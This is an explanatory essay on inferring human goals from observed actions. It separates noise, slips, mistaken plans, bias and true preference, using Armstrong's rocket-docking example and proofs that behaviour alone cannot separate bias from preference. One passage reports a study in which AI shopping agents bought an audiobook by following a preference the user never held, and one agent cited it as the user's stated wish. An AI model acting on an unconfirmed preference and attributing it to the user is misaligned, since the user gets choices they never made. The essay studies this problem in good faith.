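# Distinguishing noise, error, bias and true preference when inferring human goals from observed actions

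## What an observer has to tell apart

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers all study it, the last group partly because an AI system needs some idea of what a person wants in order to help them. Goal inference is hard mainly because people don't always take the action that best serves their goals. When an action doesn't fit the goal an observer has guessed, the person may have acted against their own goal, or the observer may have guessed the wrong one.

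A person leaves the house on a weekday morning, walks to the bus stop and turns back. An observer who had guessed that the person was going to work now has at least six possible explanations.

| Explanation | Meaning | At the bus stop |
|---|---|---|
| Execution noise | The person chose the intended action, but the body, a device or the world produced another | A crowd getting off a bus pushes the person back the way they came |
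| Slip | The person did something other than what their own plan called for | Lost in thought, the person takes the turning that leads home every evening |
| Mistaken plan | The person did what they had planned, but the plan served the goal badly | The person set out without a bus pass and has to fetch it |
| Bias | A source of mistaken plans or judgements that pushes in the same direction each time | The person always underestimates the walk, misses the bus and goes home for the car |
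| Exploration | An action meant to learn something and not to reach the goal directly | The person went to see whether the buses were running |
| Preference | What the person wants, as distinct from what the person happened to do | The person wanted a short stroll and was never going to work |

The rows overlap because biases are one cause of mistaken plans. It also matters which part of the walk went wrong. If the person forgot the pass, the outward journey was the mistake, and the turn that caught the observer's attention was sensible.

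How far the person got is some evidence of which kind of mistake they made. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses almost this case. Someone who turns back for the keys one step out of the door seems to have made a mistaken action, whereas someone who first gets all the way to the bus stop seems to have had a mistaken plan. The paper presents this as an intuition that guided the design of its experiments. It is plausible because people often notice a stray action at once, but can follow a bad plan without trouble until the fact it left out matters.

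### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists who study error separate failures of execution from failures of planning. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action the person did not intend, and excluded badly chosen goals and bad decisions from the category. In one of his examples, a man is driving to the fish store by a route that is nearly the same as his route home, so he only has to remember to leave it at one point. If that intention is not active enough when he gets there, he follows his habit and drives home without the fish.

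In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason sorts cases by whether the person meant to act at all and, if so, whether the actions went as planned. If the actions did not go as planned, the failure is a slip or a lapse. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to post a letter. If the actions went as planned but did not achieve the intended outcome, the plan was probably wrong, and Reason calls this a mistake.

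These questions are about intention, which an observer has to guess from a recording of the actions and their outcome. Slips make this harder because many of them do not look like fumbling. Reason estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are "strong habit intrusions", intact and well-organised sequences that belong to an activity other than the one the person intended. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, and six people died. He normally drove the route in a single-decker, and told the inquest that it was not in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. A log of his steering up to the bridge would have shown a competent driver on a familiar road. Similarly, each turn made by the driver who misses the fish store is consistent with wanting to go home.

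What a person does next can help an observer recognize a slip. Norman observed that people catch many of their own slips, sometimes before finishing the action, and a sudden reversal is a visible sign of this. But people can only catch a slip if they notice that they did something they didn't intend, and some of the slips he collected went unnoticed for a long time or were never noticed.

The vocabulary varies across the literature. According to *What do family physicians consider an error*, a comparison of medical definitions, Reason originally used "error" for failed execution and "mistake" for a wrong plan, but an influential Institute of Medicine report that drew on him used "error" for both. Stuart Armstrong's *Goal completion: noise, errors, bias, prejudice, preference and complexity*, which works through the case of a pilot docking a rocket, uses "error" for selecting the wrong action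 (a slip, in the table's terms) and "bias" for following the wrong plan, whether or not the fault recurs. Alanqary and colleagues use "mistaken actions" for the results of both carelessness and poor motor control, so the term covers both slips and execution noise. *Limited or Biased* (2022), on modelling investors, divides human failings into random errors and systematic deviations, and does not distinguish wrong plans from failed execution.

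Exploration falls outside all of these schemes because it is not a failure. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played puzzle games whose rules and goals they had to discover. They point out that a player who keeps pushing the same object might be running an experiment, carrying out a solution or persisting in a false belief. A well-chosen experiment and a blunder can add the same number of moves to the shortest route to the goal.

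### Trajectories, rewards and planners

To let a computer make such judgements, researchers describe the problem with three standard parts. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of a person's situations and actions. A *reward function* describes what the person wants by assigning a number to each situation or action. A *planner* is whatever turns those wants into actions, including every limit and bias the person has. The observer sees only the trajectory and has to infer the reward function from it by assuming something about the planner.

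In machine learning, this reasoning is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to Ng and Russell in 2000 and describe what they believe is its largest published application, a model of route preferences that Google fitted to 110 million trips. Cognitive scientists developed a closely related idea, *inverse planning*, to explain how people understand one another. In this account, an observer uses a model of planning to work out which goal would best explain someone's actions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) credits the idea to Baker and colleagues in 2009.

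Inverse planning rests on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a goal $g$ and observed actions $a$,

$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}.$$

$P(g)$ is how probable the goal seemed before the observer saw the actions. $P(a \mid g)$, the likelihood, is how probable these actions would be if the person had that goal. The denominator sums $P(a \mid g)P(g)$ over every goal the observer is considering, so that the resulting probabilities add up to one.

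The difficulty lies in the likelihood. To work out how probable it is that a commuter turns at the bus stop, the observer needs a model of how commuters plan and how often they get it wrong. The observer can also treat this model as uncertain and infer it together with the goal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this by applying Bayes' rule to whole candidate agents, each with its own wants, beliefs, degree of impatience and level of noise. However, more combinations can then fit the same walk, and later proofs show how severe that problem becomes when behaviour is the only evidence.

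### The Boltzmann model

Most work uses one particular planner. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

$$P(\text{action}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value}).$$

$\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. "Softmax" and "multinomial logit" are other names for the same formula. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, and lists training language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers as one of its uses.

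Suppose waiting for the bus is worth 1 to a commuter at the stop, and turning back is worth 0. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the two exponentials are $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ and $e^{0} = 1$, so the commuter waits with probability $1.65/2.65$, about 62%, and turns back 38% of the time. If $\beta$ is 5, the first exponential is about 148, and the commuter turns back only 0.7% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the value, so $\beta$ can't be interpreted without knowing the units of value.

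If turning back is twice as bad, with a gap of 2 instead of 1, its probability falls from 38% to 27% at the low $\beta$ and from 0.7% to about one in 22,000 at the high $\beta$. In this model, then, the worse an error is, the less often people make it. That is reasonable for a shopper choosing between two similar jams. It fits the Welsh bus driver much less well, because his slip came from habit and the height of the bridge did not make it less likely.

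Putting the formula into Bayes' rule shows that the observer's inference depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose nine in ten people who walk to that stop are commuters and one in ten is out for a stroll, and that a stroller, having no reason to prefer either direction, turns back half the time. If $\beta$ is 0.5, seeing someone turn back raises the probability that the person is a stroller only from 10% to 13%, because commuters who err this much also turn back often. If $\beta$ is 5, the probability rises to 89%, so the observer takes the same turn as evidence of what the person wants rather than as noise.

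Both readings leave out the forgotten bus pass. Suppose one commuter in twenty leaves without it and finds out at the stop, where turning back then becomes the option worth 1. If the observer includes this possibility and keeps $\beta$ at 5, the probability that the person is a commuter rises from 11% to about 50% on the same evidence, and most of that 50% is the probability of a commuter without a pass. An observer can infer a mistaken plan only if it is among the explanations they consider.

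Collecting more data does not fix the omission. In the usual form of the model, each deviation is an independent random draw, so deviations in one direction should cancel out over time. If they continue, the observer concludes that the person likes the result. Suppose the same biased commuter misses the bus and turns back every morning. Even at the low $\beta$ of 0.5, which allows for frequent errors, the two-way comparison favours the stroller explanation by the eighth morning. After twenty mornings, the observer assigns this false explanation a probability of about 97%.

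Evans and colleagues give a human example, a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. They also describe a diner, Alice, who takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a donut shop she passes near the end. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a branch closer to where she started. Her route makes sense if she discounts the future steeply and does not foresee how this will change her choice when she nears the shop. Similarly, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. An observer who has only the Boltzmann model can attribute Alice's route to a high level of noise in her choices, but not to temptation.

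*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) found environments in which the Boltzmann model predicted people no better than a random baseline because it failed to capture their systematic mistakes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that using a single fixed $\beta$ amounts to assuming that people depart from their wants through uniform noise and not through bias. The formula does not fit exploration either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that it describes an inability to optimise and is not in itself a model of learning, though one could imitate exploration by letting $\beta$ rise over time. Researchers still use the formula because it is simple and, in many settings, works tolerably. Some alternatives are cruder. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026)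 assumes that people always act rationally and make no mistakes, and lists this among its limitations.

Economists use the same equation but interpret it differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always takes the best action given passing influences on his or her preferences that only the person can see, so the choice looks random to an observer. On this reading, the commuter who turned back had a reason that morning, perhaps a headache, and made no error. Since the two accounts yield identical choice probabilities, recorded choices that fit the formula cannot show which is right, however many there are.

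### What a wrong reading costs

An assistant that reads a mistake as a want will help the person repeat it. It will keep buying the smoker cigarettes and route Alice past the donuts. The October 2026 study *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* gives a small example of AI agents acting on a false preference, although the preference came from a conversation rather than an action. An assistant had suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities, and the user never took up the suggestion. When later asked to buy another audiobook, all four agents tested followed the supposed preference without checking, and one justified its choice as "per your preference for author narration over celebrity reads".

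The opposite misreading treats a want as a mistake and overrides it. An assistant that is sure the person out for a stroll is a forgetful commuter will order a taxi to the office. In *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, Loginova and Keller (2026) build test videos of people cooking and repairing things. To guard against this misreading, they count a departure from the instructions as harmless variation unless leaving it uncorrected would plausibly change the intended outcome, spoil a later step or leave things in an incorrect state along the way. The test is sensible for a recipe, where the intended outcome is written down, but at the bus stop the intended outcome is what the observer is trying to find out.

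## A worked example: a pilot docking a rocket

Stuart Armstrong's *Goal completion* reduces the problem to a setting small enough to calculate. A pilot flies a rocket along a track of numbered squares and has to stop at a space station, which occupies the five squares from −2 to 2. Each turn, the rocket moves by its current speed, and the pilot then changes that speed by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. There is no friction, so the rocket docks only if the pilot brakes to a speed of zero on one of the station's squares.

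The pilot wants to arrive quickly but dislikes changes of ±2 because they are uncomfortable. Armstrong's *Goal completion: the rocket equations*, the post that introduced the rocket, assigns a penalty of 1 to every turn and a further 10 to every change of ±2. In 5% of cases the rocket under-accelerates, so that a change of 2 comes out as 1, or a change of 1 comes out as 0.

An AI watches the flights and tries to work out what the pilot wants. The AI knows how the rocket moves and how often it fails. Under-acceleration is execution noise. Pressing +1 when the pilot meant −1 would be a slip. Armstrong's example of a mistaken plan is a pilot who is overconfident about the rocket's reliability.

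### Noise or preference

In *Goal completion: algorithm ideas*, Armstrong explains why the AI would suspect an unstated want, using the example of a rocket that never fails. Suppose the AI knows only that the pilots want to reach a station 36 squares away in as few turns as possible. It calculates that changes of ±2 would get them there in nine turns, but the pilots use only ±1 and take twelve. With the discomfort included, the nine-turn flight would have a total penalty of 89, because it uses ±2 eight times, while the slower flight has a penalty of 12. The AI can't see the discomfort, but the three extra turns are evidence that it has missed something.

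The AI could always explain the gap by assuming that the pilots preferred exactly the moves they made. That assumption would fit the recorded flights perfectly but could go badly wrong on a new one. Armstrong therefore has the AI choose from a short list of plausible preferences, such as avoiding +2, and suggests that it ask people whether a candidate preference is real.

Once the rocket can fail, noise becomes a rival explanation. Suppose the rocket is on square −3 and moving at two squares a turn. A single −2 would dock it this turn. The AI instead records −1 and then another −1, which docks it one turn later. If the pilot dislikes −2, both changes were intended and both worked. If the pilot doesn't mind −2, the pilot asked for it, the rocket delivered only −1, and the pilot finished the job with a further −1. The probabilities of the recording under the two explanations are

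$$0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05,$$

a ratio of 19 to 1 in favour of a real dislike.

Whether the AI should believe in the dislike also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Suppose the AI prefers simple accounts of what people want and starts with odds of 20 to 1 against this extra preference. Each approach of the same kind multiplies the odds in favor of it by 19.

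| Approaches with −1, −1 | Odds for a dislike of −2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 to 1 | 5% |
| One | 0.95 to 1 | 49% |
| Two | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Three | 343 to 1 | 99.7% |

The AI is still undecided after one approach but nearly certain after three. Evidence for the opposite conclusion shifts its belief even faster. Because the rocket never delivers more than the pilot asked for, a pilot who avoids −2 could produce a −2 only by a slip, whereas a pilot who doesn't mind it would produce one on 95% of such approaches.

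The number of opportunities matters more than the number of flights. A pilot who gathers speed with six changes of +1 in a row has passed up +2 six times. To attribute this to noise, the AI would have to assume six failures, and the ratio against that is $19^6$, or about 47 million to 1. This is why, in Armstrong's example, the AI is confident after a single flight that the pilot avoids +2 but is unsure about −2, which the pilot had only one chance to use. Its uncertainty also depends on how it divides up wants. If the AI treated all changes of ±2 as one kind of discomfort, it would be confident that the pilot avoids −2 before the pilot had started braking. Armstrong lists the two as separate wants, so evidence about +2 doesn't change the AI's prior about −2.

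The calculation is correct only if the failure rate is accurate. If the rocket under-accelerated 20% of the time, each approach would favour the dislike by only 4 to 1, and after three approaches the odds would be about 3 to 1 instead of 343 to 1. The failures also have to be independent. A jammed control that turns every −2 into −1 would produce the same recording on every approach, and the AI would become more and more confident of a dislike that the pilot doesn't have.

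More importantly, the table compares only two explanations. A reader of Armstrong's first rocket post wondered whether an AI that saw experts avoid large accelerations should infer a real constraint or just a lack of creativity. A pilot who had never thought of using −2, or who wrongly believed it would break the rocket, would brake with −1, −1 every time. These mistaken plans predict the recording exactly as well as a real dislike does, so the odds between them and the dislike never change, however many approaches the AI sees. Another reader pointed out that human pilots might spend ten turns on a paper checklist that an AI could complete in one. An AI that mistook the delay for something people want would wait for no reason.

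Armstrong wrote in the docking post that more trajectories would rapidly improve the AI's ability to tell preference from noise. The table supports that claim, but as he later argued in *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, the claim does not extend to recurring faults.

### Slip or mistaken plan

A second approach shows how the AI might recognize a mistaken plan. If the rocket never failed, the best strategy from the pilot's current position would be to accelerate by +1 for three more turns and then brake by −1 all the way in. Because braking sometimes fails, the pilot should start braking now, but accelerates instead.

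Execution noise can't explain this, because under-acceleration turns a −1 into a 0 and never into a +1. Armstrong considers three other explanations. The pilot may have meant to do −1 but done +1 by mistake. The pilot may be overconfident and following the plan that would be ideal for a perfect rocket. Or the pilot may not want to dock.

Armstrong gives no probabilities here, but some plausible ones show how the reasoning would go. Leave aside for now the possibility that the pilot doesn't want to dock. Suppose one pilot in ten is overconfident, the rest make a slip on 5% of moves, and each kind of pilot otherwise acts as expected 95% of the time. After the first wrong move, the probability that the pilot is overconfident is

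$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 68\%.$$

The AI learns much more from the next move. A pilot who slipped should try to undo the damage, probably by braking at once, while an overconfident pilot should keep accelerating. The probability of overconfidence falls from 68% to 10% if the pilot brakes, and rises to about 98% if the pilot accelerates again.

The fall to 10% returns the AI to its starting estimate. An overconfident pilot would have made a move typical of overconfidence and then an untypical one, while a careful pilot who slipped would have made an untypical move and then a typical one. Under these assumptions, the two sequences are equally probable. A prompt repair therefore cancels the suspicion raised by the wrong move, but it isn't evidence that the pilot is better than average. One more well-timed brake would provide that evidence, lowering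 the probability of overconfidence to about 0.6%.

As in the bus stop example, the two pilots differ in what they can notice. A pilot who accelerates when he meant to brake immediately feels the rocket speed up, while an overconfident pilot has no sign of trouble until the rocket arrives too fast. *Detection of Everyday Errors*, a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, makes a similar distinction between errors people detect from the action itself and those they detect from its outcome.

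The 95% figures are generous. *Error Cancellation During Early Task Performance* notes that earlier evidence for rapid cancellation of errors comes from hasty slips in highly practised tasks. If pilots reversed only half of their slips on the next turn, the probability of overconfidence after a second acceleration would be 80% rather than 98%. People sometimes catch their mistaken plans early too. In one study that Alexander (1998) reviews in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, people solving statistics problems noticed 87% of their execution errors and 52% of their wrong methods. The more often overconfident pilots correct their plans in time, the weaker a reversal is as evidence of a slip.

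The end of the flight helps show whether the pilot wants to dock. Armstrong expects an overconfident pilot to make desperate adjustments after realising that the plan won't work. A pilot with no interest in the station would have little reason to make those adjustments, and could just fly past.

One of Armstrong's readers proposed a further explanation, in which the pilot makes no mistake. Perhaps the pilot knows that accelerating now could force a −2 later, and doesn't mind very much. If a turn with −2 carries a penalty of 10 and any other turn carries a penalty of 1, needing −2 adds 9 to the total. An acceleration that saves one turn is then worth the risk if the chance of needing −2 is below one in nine, or about 11%. If the penalty for a turn with −2 is only 4, that threshold rises to one in three.

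This pilot would also accelerate several times in a row and sometimes brake hard at the end, so persistence alone does not show that a plan is mistaken. Telling the pilot how often the rocket fails might distinguish the two cases, because this would be new information to a pilot who believed the rocket was perfect but not to one who had already weighed the risk. It would not help with a pilot who knows the failure rate but expects to overcome it by willpower, which Armstrong also counts as overconfidence.

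### Comparing flights and descriptions

Suppose an overconfident pilot usually arrives too fast, overshoots, and shuffles back and forth until the rocket is at rest inside the station. From a single recording, we can't tell whether the pilot is correcting a bad approach or enjoys shuffling. Armstrong proposes looking at the flights that go well. Sometimes every acceleration works, and the overconfident pilot's plan brings the rocket in perfectly. If the pilot doesn't shuffle on those flights, the shuffling was probably a way to correct a bad approach rather than something the pilot wanted for its own sake.

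The AI would probably see a flight like this soon, because a trip with twelve changes of ±1 has a $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, chance of going entirely to plan. Suppose that pilots who enjoy the shuffle perform it on 95% of arrivals, and that overconfident pilots skip it on 95% of perfect ones. Each perfect arrival without a shuffle then favours overconfidence by 19 to 1. This comparison assumes that pilots who enjoy the shuffle enjoy it however well the approach went. A reward function that valued the shuffle only after a poor approach would fit every flight, so the AI needs some reason outside the recordings to consider that preference unlikely.

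A pilot who avoids ±2 out of a false fear that the rocket will fall apart behaves the same way every time, so comparing ordinary flights won't reveal the fear. Armstrong suggests that the AI change what it tells the pilot. It could report "we have an acceleration of +2" on one flight and "we have the highest safe acceleration" on another. Both describe the same acceleration, so a pilot who finds +2 uncomfortable should dislike it either way, but a frightened pilot should respond differently to the second report.

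The second report tests for this fear by stating that +2 is safe, which is what the frightened pilot doubts. If the pilot then starts using +2, the AI has learned that a belief about safety was holding the pilot back. If nothing changes, the pilot may dislike the acceleration or may not believe the AI.

The test is harder to interpret when neither description corrects a false belief. When people choose differently depending on which of two equivalent descriptions they read, psychologists call it a framing effect, and many treat it as a clear sign of irrationality. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt this. The first is that a speaker's choice of words often carries information. In one experiment, participants describing a research team's record to a manager were more likely to give the number of successes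 for a strong team than for a weak one. So a listener who thinks better of a team after hearing that it had 30 successes out of 50 than after hearing that it had 20 failures may be sensibly inferring what the speaker thinks of the team.

Second, people may not have a complete set of preferences for a description to distort. Someone might value a hat at between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which buying it stops being worthwhile. If they accept an offer to buy it for $15 when the offer is described one way and refuse when it is described another way, neither choice goes against their preferences. Similarly, a pilot may never have settled how much discomfort a saved turn is worth. If the pilot's choices changed with an AI's wording, the AI would be wrong to conclude that one of them was a mistake.

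The AI can try to reduce the first problem by making its wording less informative, but the evidence suggests this only partly works. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 participants. Framing effects consistently shrank when the speaker was a competitor rather than a collaborator, as expected if listeners normally take the wording as advice. Making the speaker seem less free to choose the words weakened the effect only in some cases. This is a problem for a helpful AI, because a pilot who trusts it has good reason to read a recommendation into whatever it says.

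Armstrong later came to doubt that an AI could interpret such tests from observation alone. In *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, he imagines an auctioneer who describes milk chocolate as sweet and dark chocolate as sour. A buyer who values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30 bids those amounts. A buyer with the opposite tastes would make the same bids if a pleasant word raised their bid by €10 and an unpleasant one lowered it by €10. The AI could call the dark chocolate "full-bodied" and see whether the bid rises. But to interpret the result, it would need to know that people find "full-bodied" more pleasant than "sour", and to assume that they don't value the words themselves. Armstrong thinks assumptions like these are true of people, but that they have to come from somewhere other than the recorded bids. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational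 agents*, which he wrote with Sören Mindermann, develops the general argument.

### Prejudices and the Wagner test

Some influences on behaviour are hard to class as either wants or mistakes. Armstrong defines a *prejudice* as a preference that a person has but would not agree with if it were pointed out to them. He gives racism and sexism as obvious examples. In his rocket example, the pilot listens to opera and unconsciously presses harder on the accelerator during Wagner's "Ride of the Valkyries". To an observer, this looks just like a preference for flying fast to Wagner.

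To tell them apart, Armstrong proposes that the AI offer to reveal the music selection while the pilot is planning the flight, perhaps for a small price. A pilot who really wants to fly fast to Wagner can use this information, because a faster flight needs a different plan. If Wagner comes up on half the flights, and knowing this in advance saves two turns whenever it does, the information is worth up to one turn per flight. A pilot with an unconscious prejudice would see no reason to pay. The AI can then ask this pilot about the habit and, if the pilot is happy with it, count it as a preference after all.

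The test relies on people seeking out information that matters to their plans and ignoring information that doesn't, but often they do neither. *Measuring information preferences*, which drew on more than 2,300 people, found that many preferred not to have information even when it was free. A pilot who declines the playlist might still have a real preference for flying fast when Wagner is playing.

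Accepting the offer is also ambiguous. In an early version of *Blinding curiosity*, Fath, Larrick and Soll (2018) asked people to rate a painting and let them choose whether to learn the artist's name first. About 60% chose to learn it, and those who learned that the artist was famous gave inflated ratings. In a later dissertation, *Exploring Preferences for 'Blinding' One's Own Judgment*, Fath (2020) found that people often chose to see potentially biasing information even while acknowledging that they shouldn't. So a pilot might ask for the playlist out of curiosity, and charging for it would deter only pilots who value satisfying that curiosity at less than the price.

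Armstrong's *known prejudices* are prejudices that a person is aware of and dislikes but can't correct. A pilot who knows about the effect of Wagner might pay for the playlist to take Wagner off it. This pilot appears to prefer never to hear Wagner while flying, and to fly faster if Wagner comes on. Armstrong says that neither is a real preference. What the pilot does with the playlist is better evidence of the pilot's preferences than whether the pilot pays for it, because someone who wanted to fly fast to Wagner would have no reason to remove the music.

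The simplest alternative is to ask people to list the prejudices they want to lose. Armstrong expects some of these lists to be incomplete or inaccurate. A pilot might report wanting to stop speeding up when opera plays, when only Wagner has that effect. An AI that took the report literally would also look for the prejudice on flights with other opera, where it never appears.

### Where the signs fail

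Whether someone repairs an action helps identify a slip only when repair is possible. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) describes a 1985 rail accident near Flaujac, France. A traffic controller sent a train onto a single-track line before a late train coming the other way had arrived. He realised his error almost immediately, but he had no way to contact the driver, and 35 people died. A log of his signals would show a wrong action and no attempt to correct it.

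If neither a person who slipped nor a person with a mistaken plan can act afterward, the absence of a correction is equally likely under both explanations, so the estimate should stay at 68%. An observer who treated the missing correction as persistence would instead raise it to 98%, the same increase as in the pilot's case. For the rocket example, Armstrong suggests looking for a switch to a completely different strategy when a slip can't be undone, which helps if the pilot still has some choice left.

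People also persist in slips they haven't noticed, like Norman's driver heading home without the fish. A pilot who absent-mindedly flies yesterday's approach would accelerate for several turns in a row, and an AI using the calculation above would almost certainly label that pilot overconfident. To avoid this mistake, the AI would have to include habit as a separate explanation and know what the pilot usually does.

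A mistaken plan can be just as hard to detect when the pilot has learned to compensate for it. Armstrong describes an overconfident pilot with compensating habits who approaches the station too cautiously and then manoeuvres wildly at the end, when errors are easier to correct. Armstrong does not know how the AI should interpret this. The cautious phase suggests that the pilot thinks the rocket fails more often than it does, and the reckless phase suggests that the pilot thinks it never fails. No fixed belief about the rocket explains both phases, so an AI that considers only fixed beliefs may conclude that the pilot likes flying this way. Testing the pilot on a route too short for the cautious phase might reveal the overconfidence that the habit normally hides, or it might only show that the pilot copes badly with an unfamiliar route.

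Finally, the AI's prior can hide real preferences, particularly ones that rarely affect what a person does. The 20 to 1 odds against a dislike of −2 came from a penalty on complicated accounts of what people want. A harsher penalty does little damage when a situation recurs often. Even if the AI started at a million to one against the dislike, five approaches would make the dislike more likely than not. But many things people care about come up only once or twice in a set of recordings, and the AI would dismiss these as noise. Armstrong worries that an AI will underestimate how complex human desires are, and suggests removing the penalty up to some reasonable number of wants. Removing it here would make the prior odds even, and a single approach would then put the dislike of −2 at 95%.

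He adds that the AI should count only wants relevant to the situation. A pilot may also like chocolate, sunlight and films with good dialogue, but none of these affects how the rocket docks. If the AI favoured longer lists of wants, it could add sunlight instead of the dislike of −2, and the longer list would explain the braking no better than before.

Without the penalty, the AI may make the opposite mistake and treat prejudices and biases as preferences. Armstrong suggests estimating how many preferences, prejudices and biases people have in total, which he thinks is easier than estimating the number of true preferences, and then sorting them using tests like those above. The tests are essential because if the AI can't tell that the pilot's fear of breaking the rocket is a false belief, it will keep protecting the pilot from an acceleration the pilot would gladly have used.

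## Proofs that actions alone cannot separate bias from preference

In the rocket example, the pilot would brake in exactly the same way whether they disliked −2 or wrongly feared it, so more flights could never change the odds between the two explanations. Armstrong's simplest illustration of this problem uses *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. In a classic experiment, researchers asked American students whether they would buy a product for the price given by the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked how much they would pay. The digits strongly affected the amounts they gave.

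Armstrong models a person who values a cordless keyboard at $25, plus random noise with a standard deviation of $5. If the person has just thought of a number, the amount they offer, in dollars, becomes

$$\text{offer} = \tfrac{3}{4} \times 25 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \text{number} + \text{noise}.$$

On average, people whose digits are 10 offer $21.25, and people whose digits are 90 offer $41.25. If the digits average 50, the offers average $31.25.

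An average of $31.25 over 100 offers almost rules out the explanation that the keyboard is worth $25 and the rest is random noise. Noise alone would produce a single offer of at least $31.25 about one time in ten, but it averages out over many offers, so the average of 100 should be within about $1 of $25.

Two explanations remain. The person may be a biased planner with a simple reward, who values the keyboard at $25 but whose judgement the number distorts. Or they may be an unbiased planner with a strange reward, who really does value the keyboard more just after thinking of a bigger number. Both explanations predict the same offers with the same scatter, so the observer cannot learn which is right, however many offers they collect.

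Neither explanation is simpler, because the same formula appears in the planner in one case and in the reward in the other. The observer could penalise complicated rewards more heavily than complicated planners, which would give the right answer here. But as Armstrong points out, people have complicated preferences about things like cooking and music, and this rule would tend to treat those as biases too.

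The choice of explanation affects what an assistant that shops for the person should do. If the keyboard costs $35 and the person has just thought of 90, the assistant should buy it only under the second explanation. Under that explanation, it could even make every purchase more valuable by reading out a large number beforehand.

### The general argument

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that the same problem arises for any behaviour. They assume the observer knows the person's complete *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and how the world responds. No real observer could know this much. This observer can already predict every action, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. The observer must still split the policy, $\pi$, into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$. A pair is a possible decomposition if the planner, given that reward, produces the policy,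 that is, if $p(R) = \pi$.

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. The one-line proof takes $p$ to be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any set of preferences.

To apply Bayes' rule, the observer needs the likelihood of the policy under each reward function,

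$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and cannot calculate it without first deciding how probable each planner is.

A two-situation policy shows how different the possible decompositions can be. Suppose a shop sells the keyboard for $30, and ignore the noise. The person refuses it after thinking of 10 and buys it after thinking of 90. Most people would explain this by saying that the keyboard is worth $25, so that buying it always loses $5, and that anchoring sometimes makes the person buy it anyway. Mindermann and Armstrong construct three other decompositions, which they call *degenerate*, that fit any policy:

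- **The indifferent planner with zero reward.** The person wants nothing and just follows the rule "refuse after 10, buy after 90".
- **The greedy planner with a reward for doing what was done.** The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. After 10, refusing earns 1 and buying earns 0, so the person refuses. After 90, buying earns 1 and refusing earns 0, so the person buys.
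- **The double negative.** The planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. After 10, refusing earns −1 and buying earns 0, so the person refuses. After 90, buying earns −1, so the person buys.

Reversing both the preference and the planner in the sensible decomposition also leaves the actions unchanged. Perhaps the person enjoys overpaying by $5, but has a planner that pursues the opposite of everything they want and is also subject to anchoring. This person would still refuse after an anchor of 10 and buy after an anchor of 90.

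All five decompositions predict the same behaviour, but an AI that took over the shopping and maximised the inferred reward would act very differently depending on which one it used.

| Decomposition | AI's choice after 10 | AI's choice after 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored planner, keyboard worth $25 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Either | Either |
| Greedy planner, reward for doing what was done | Refuse | Buy |
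| Double negative of the greedy pair | Buy | Refuse |
| Double negative of the anchored pair | Buy | Buy |

Every possible way of shopping is the best one under some explanation of the same person.

The AI might hope to find a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that it can't. They measured failure by *regret*, the gap between the most reward available and the reward a policy actually earns. For every policy $\pi$,

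$$\max_{R}\,\text{Regret}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi', R}\,\text{Regret}(\pi', R),$$

so there is always some reward function under which the policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible failure.

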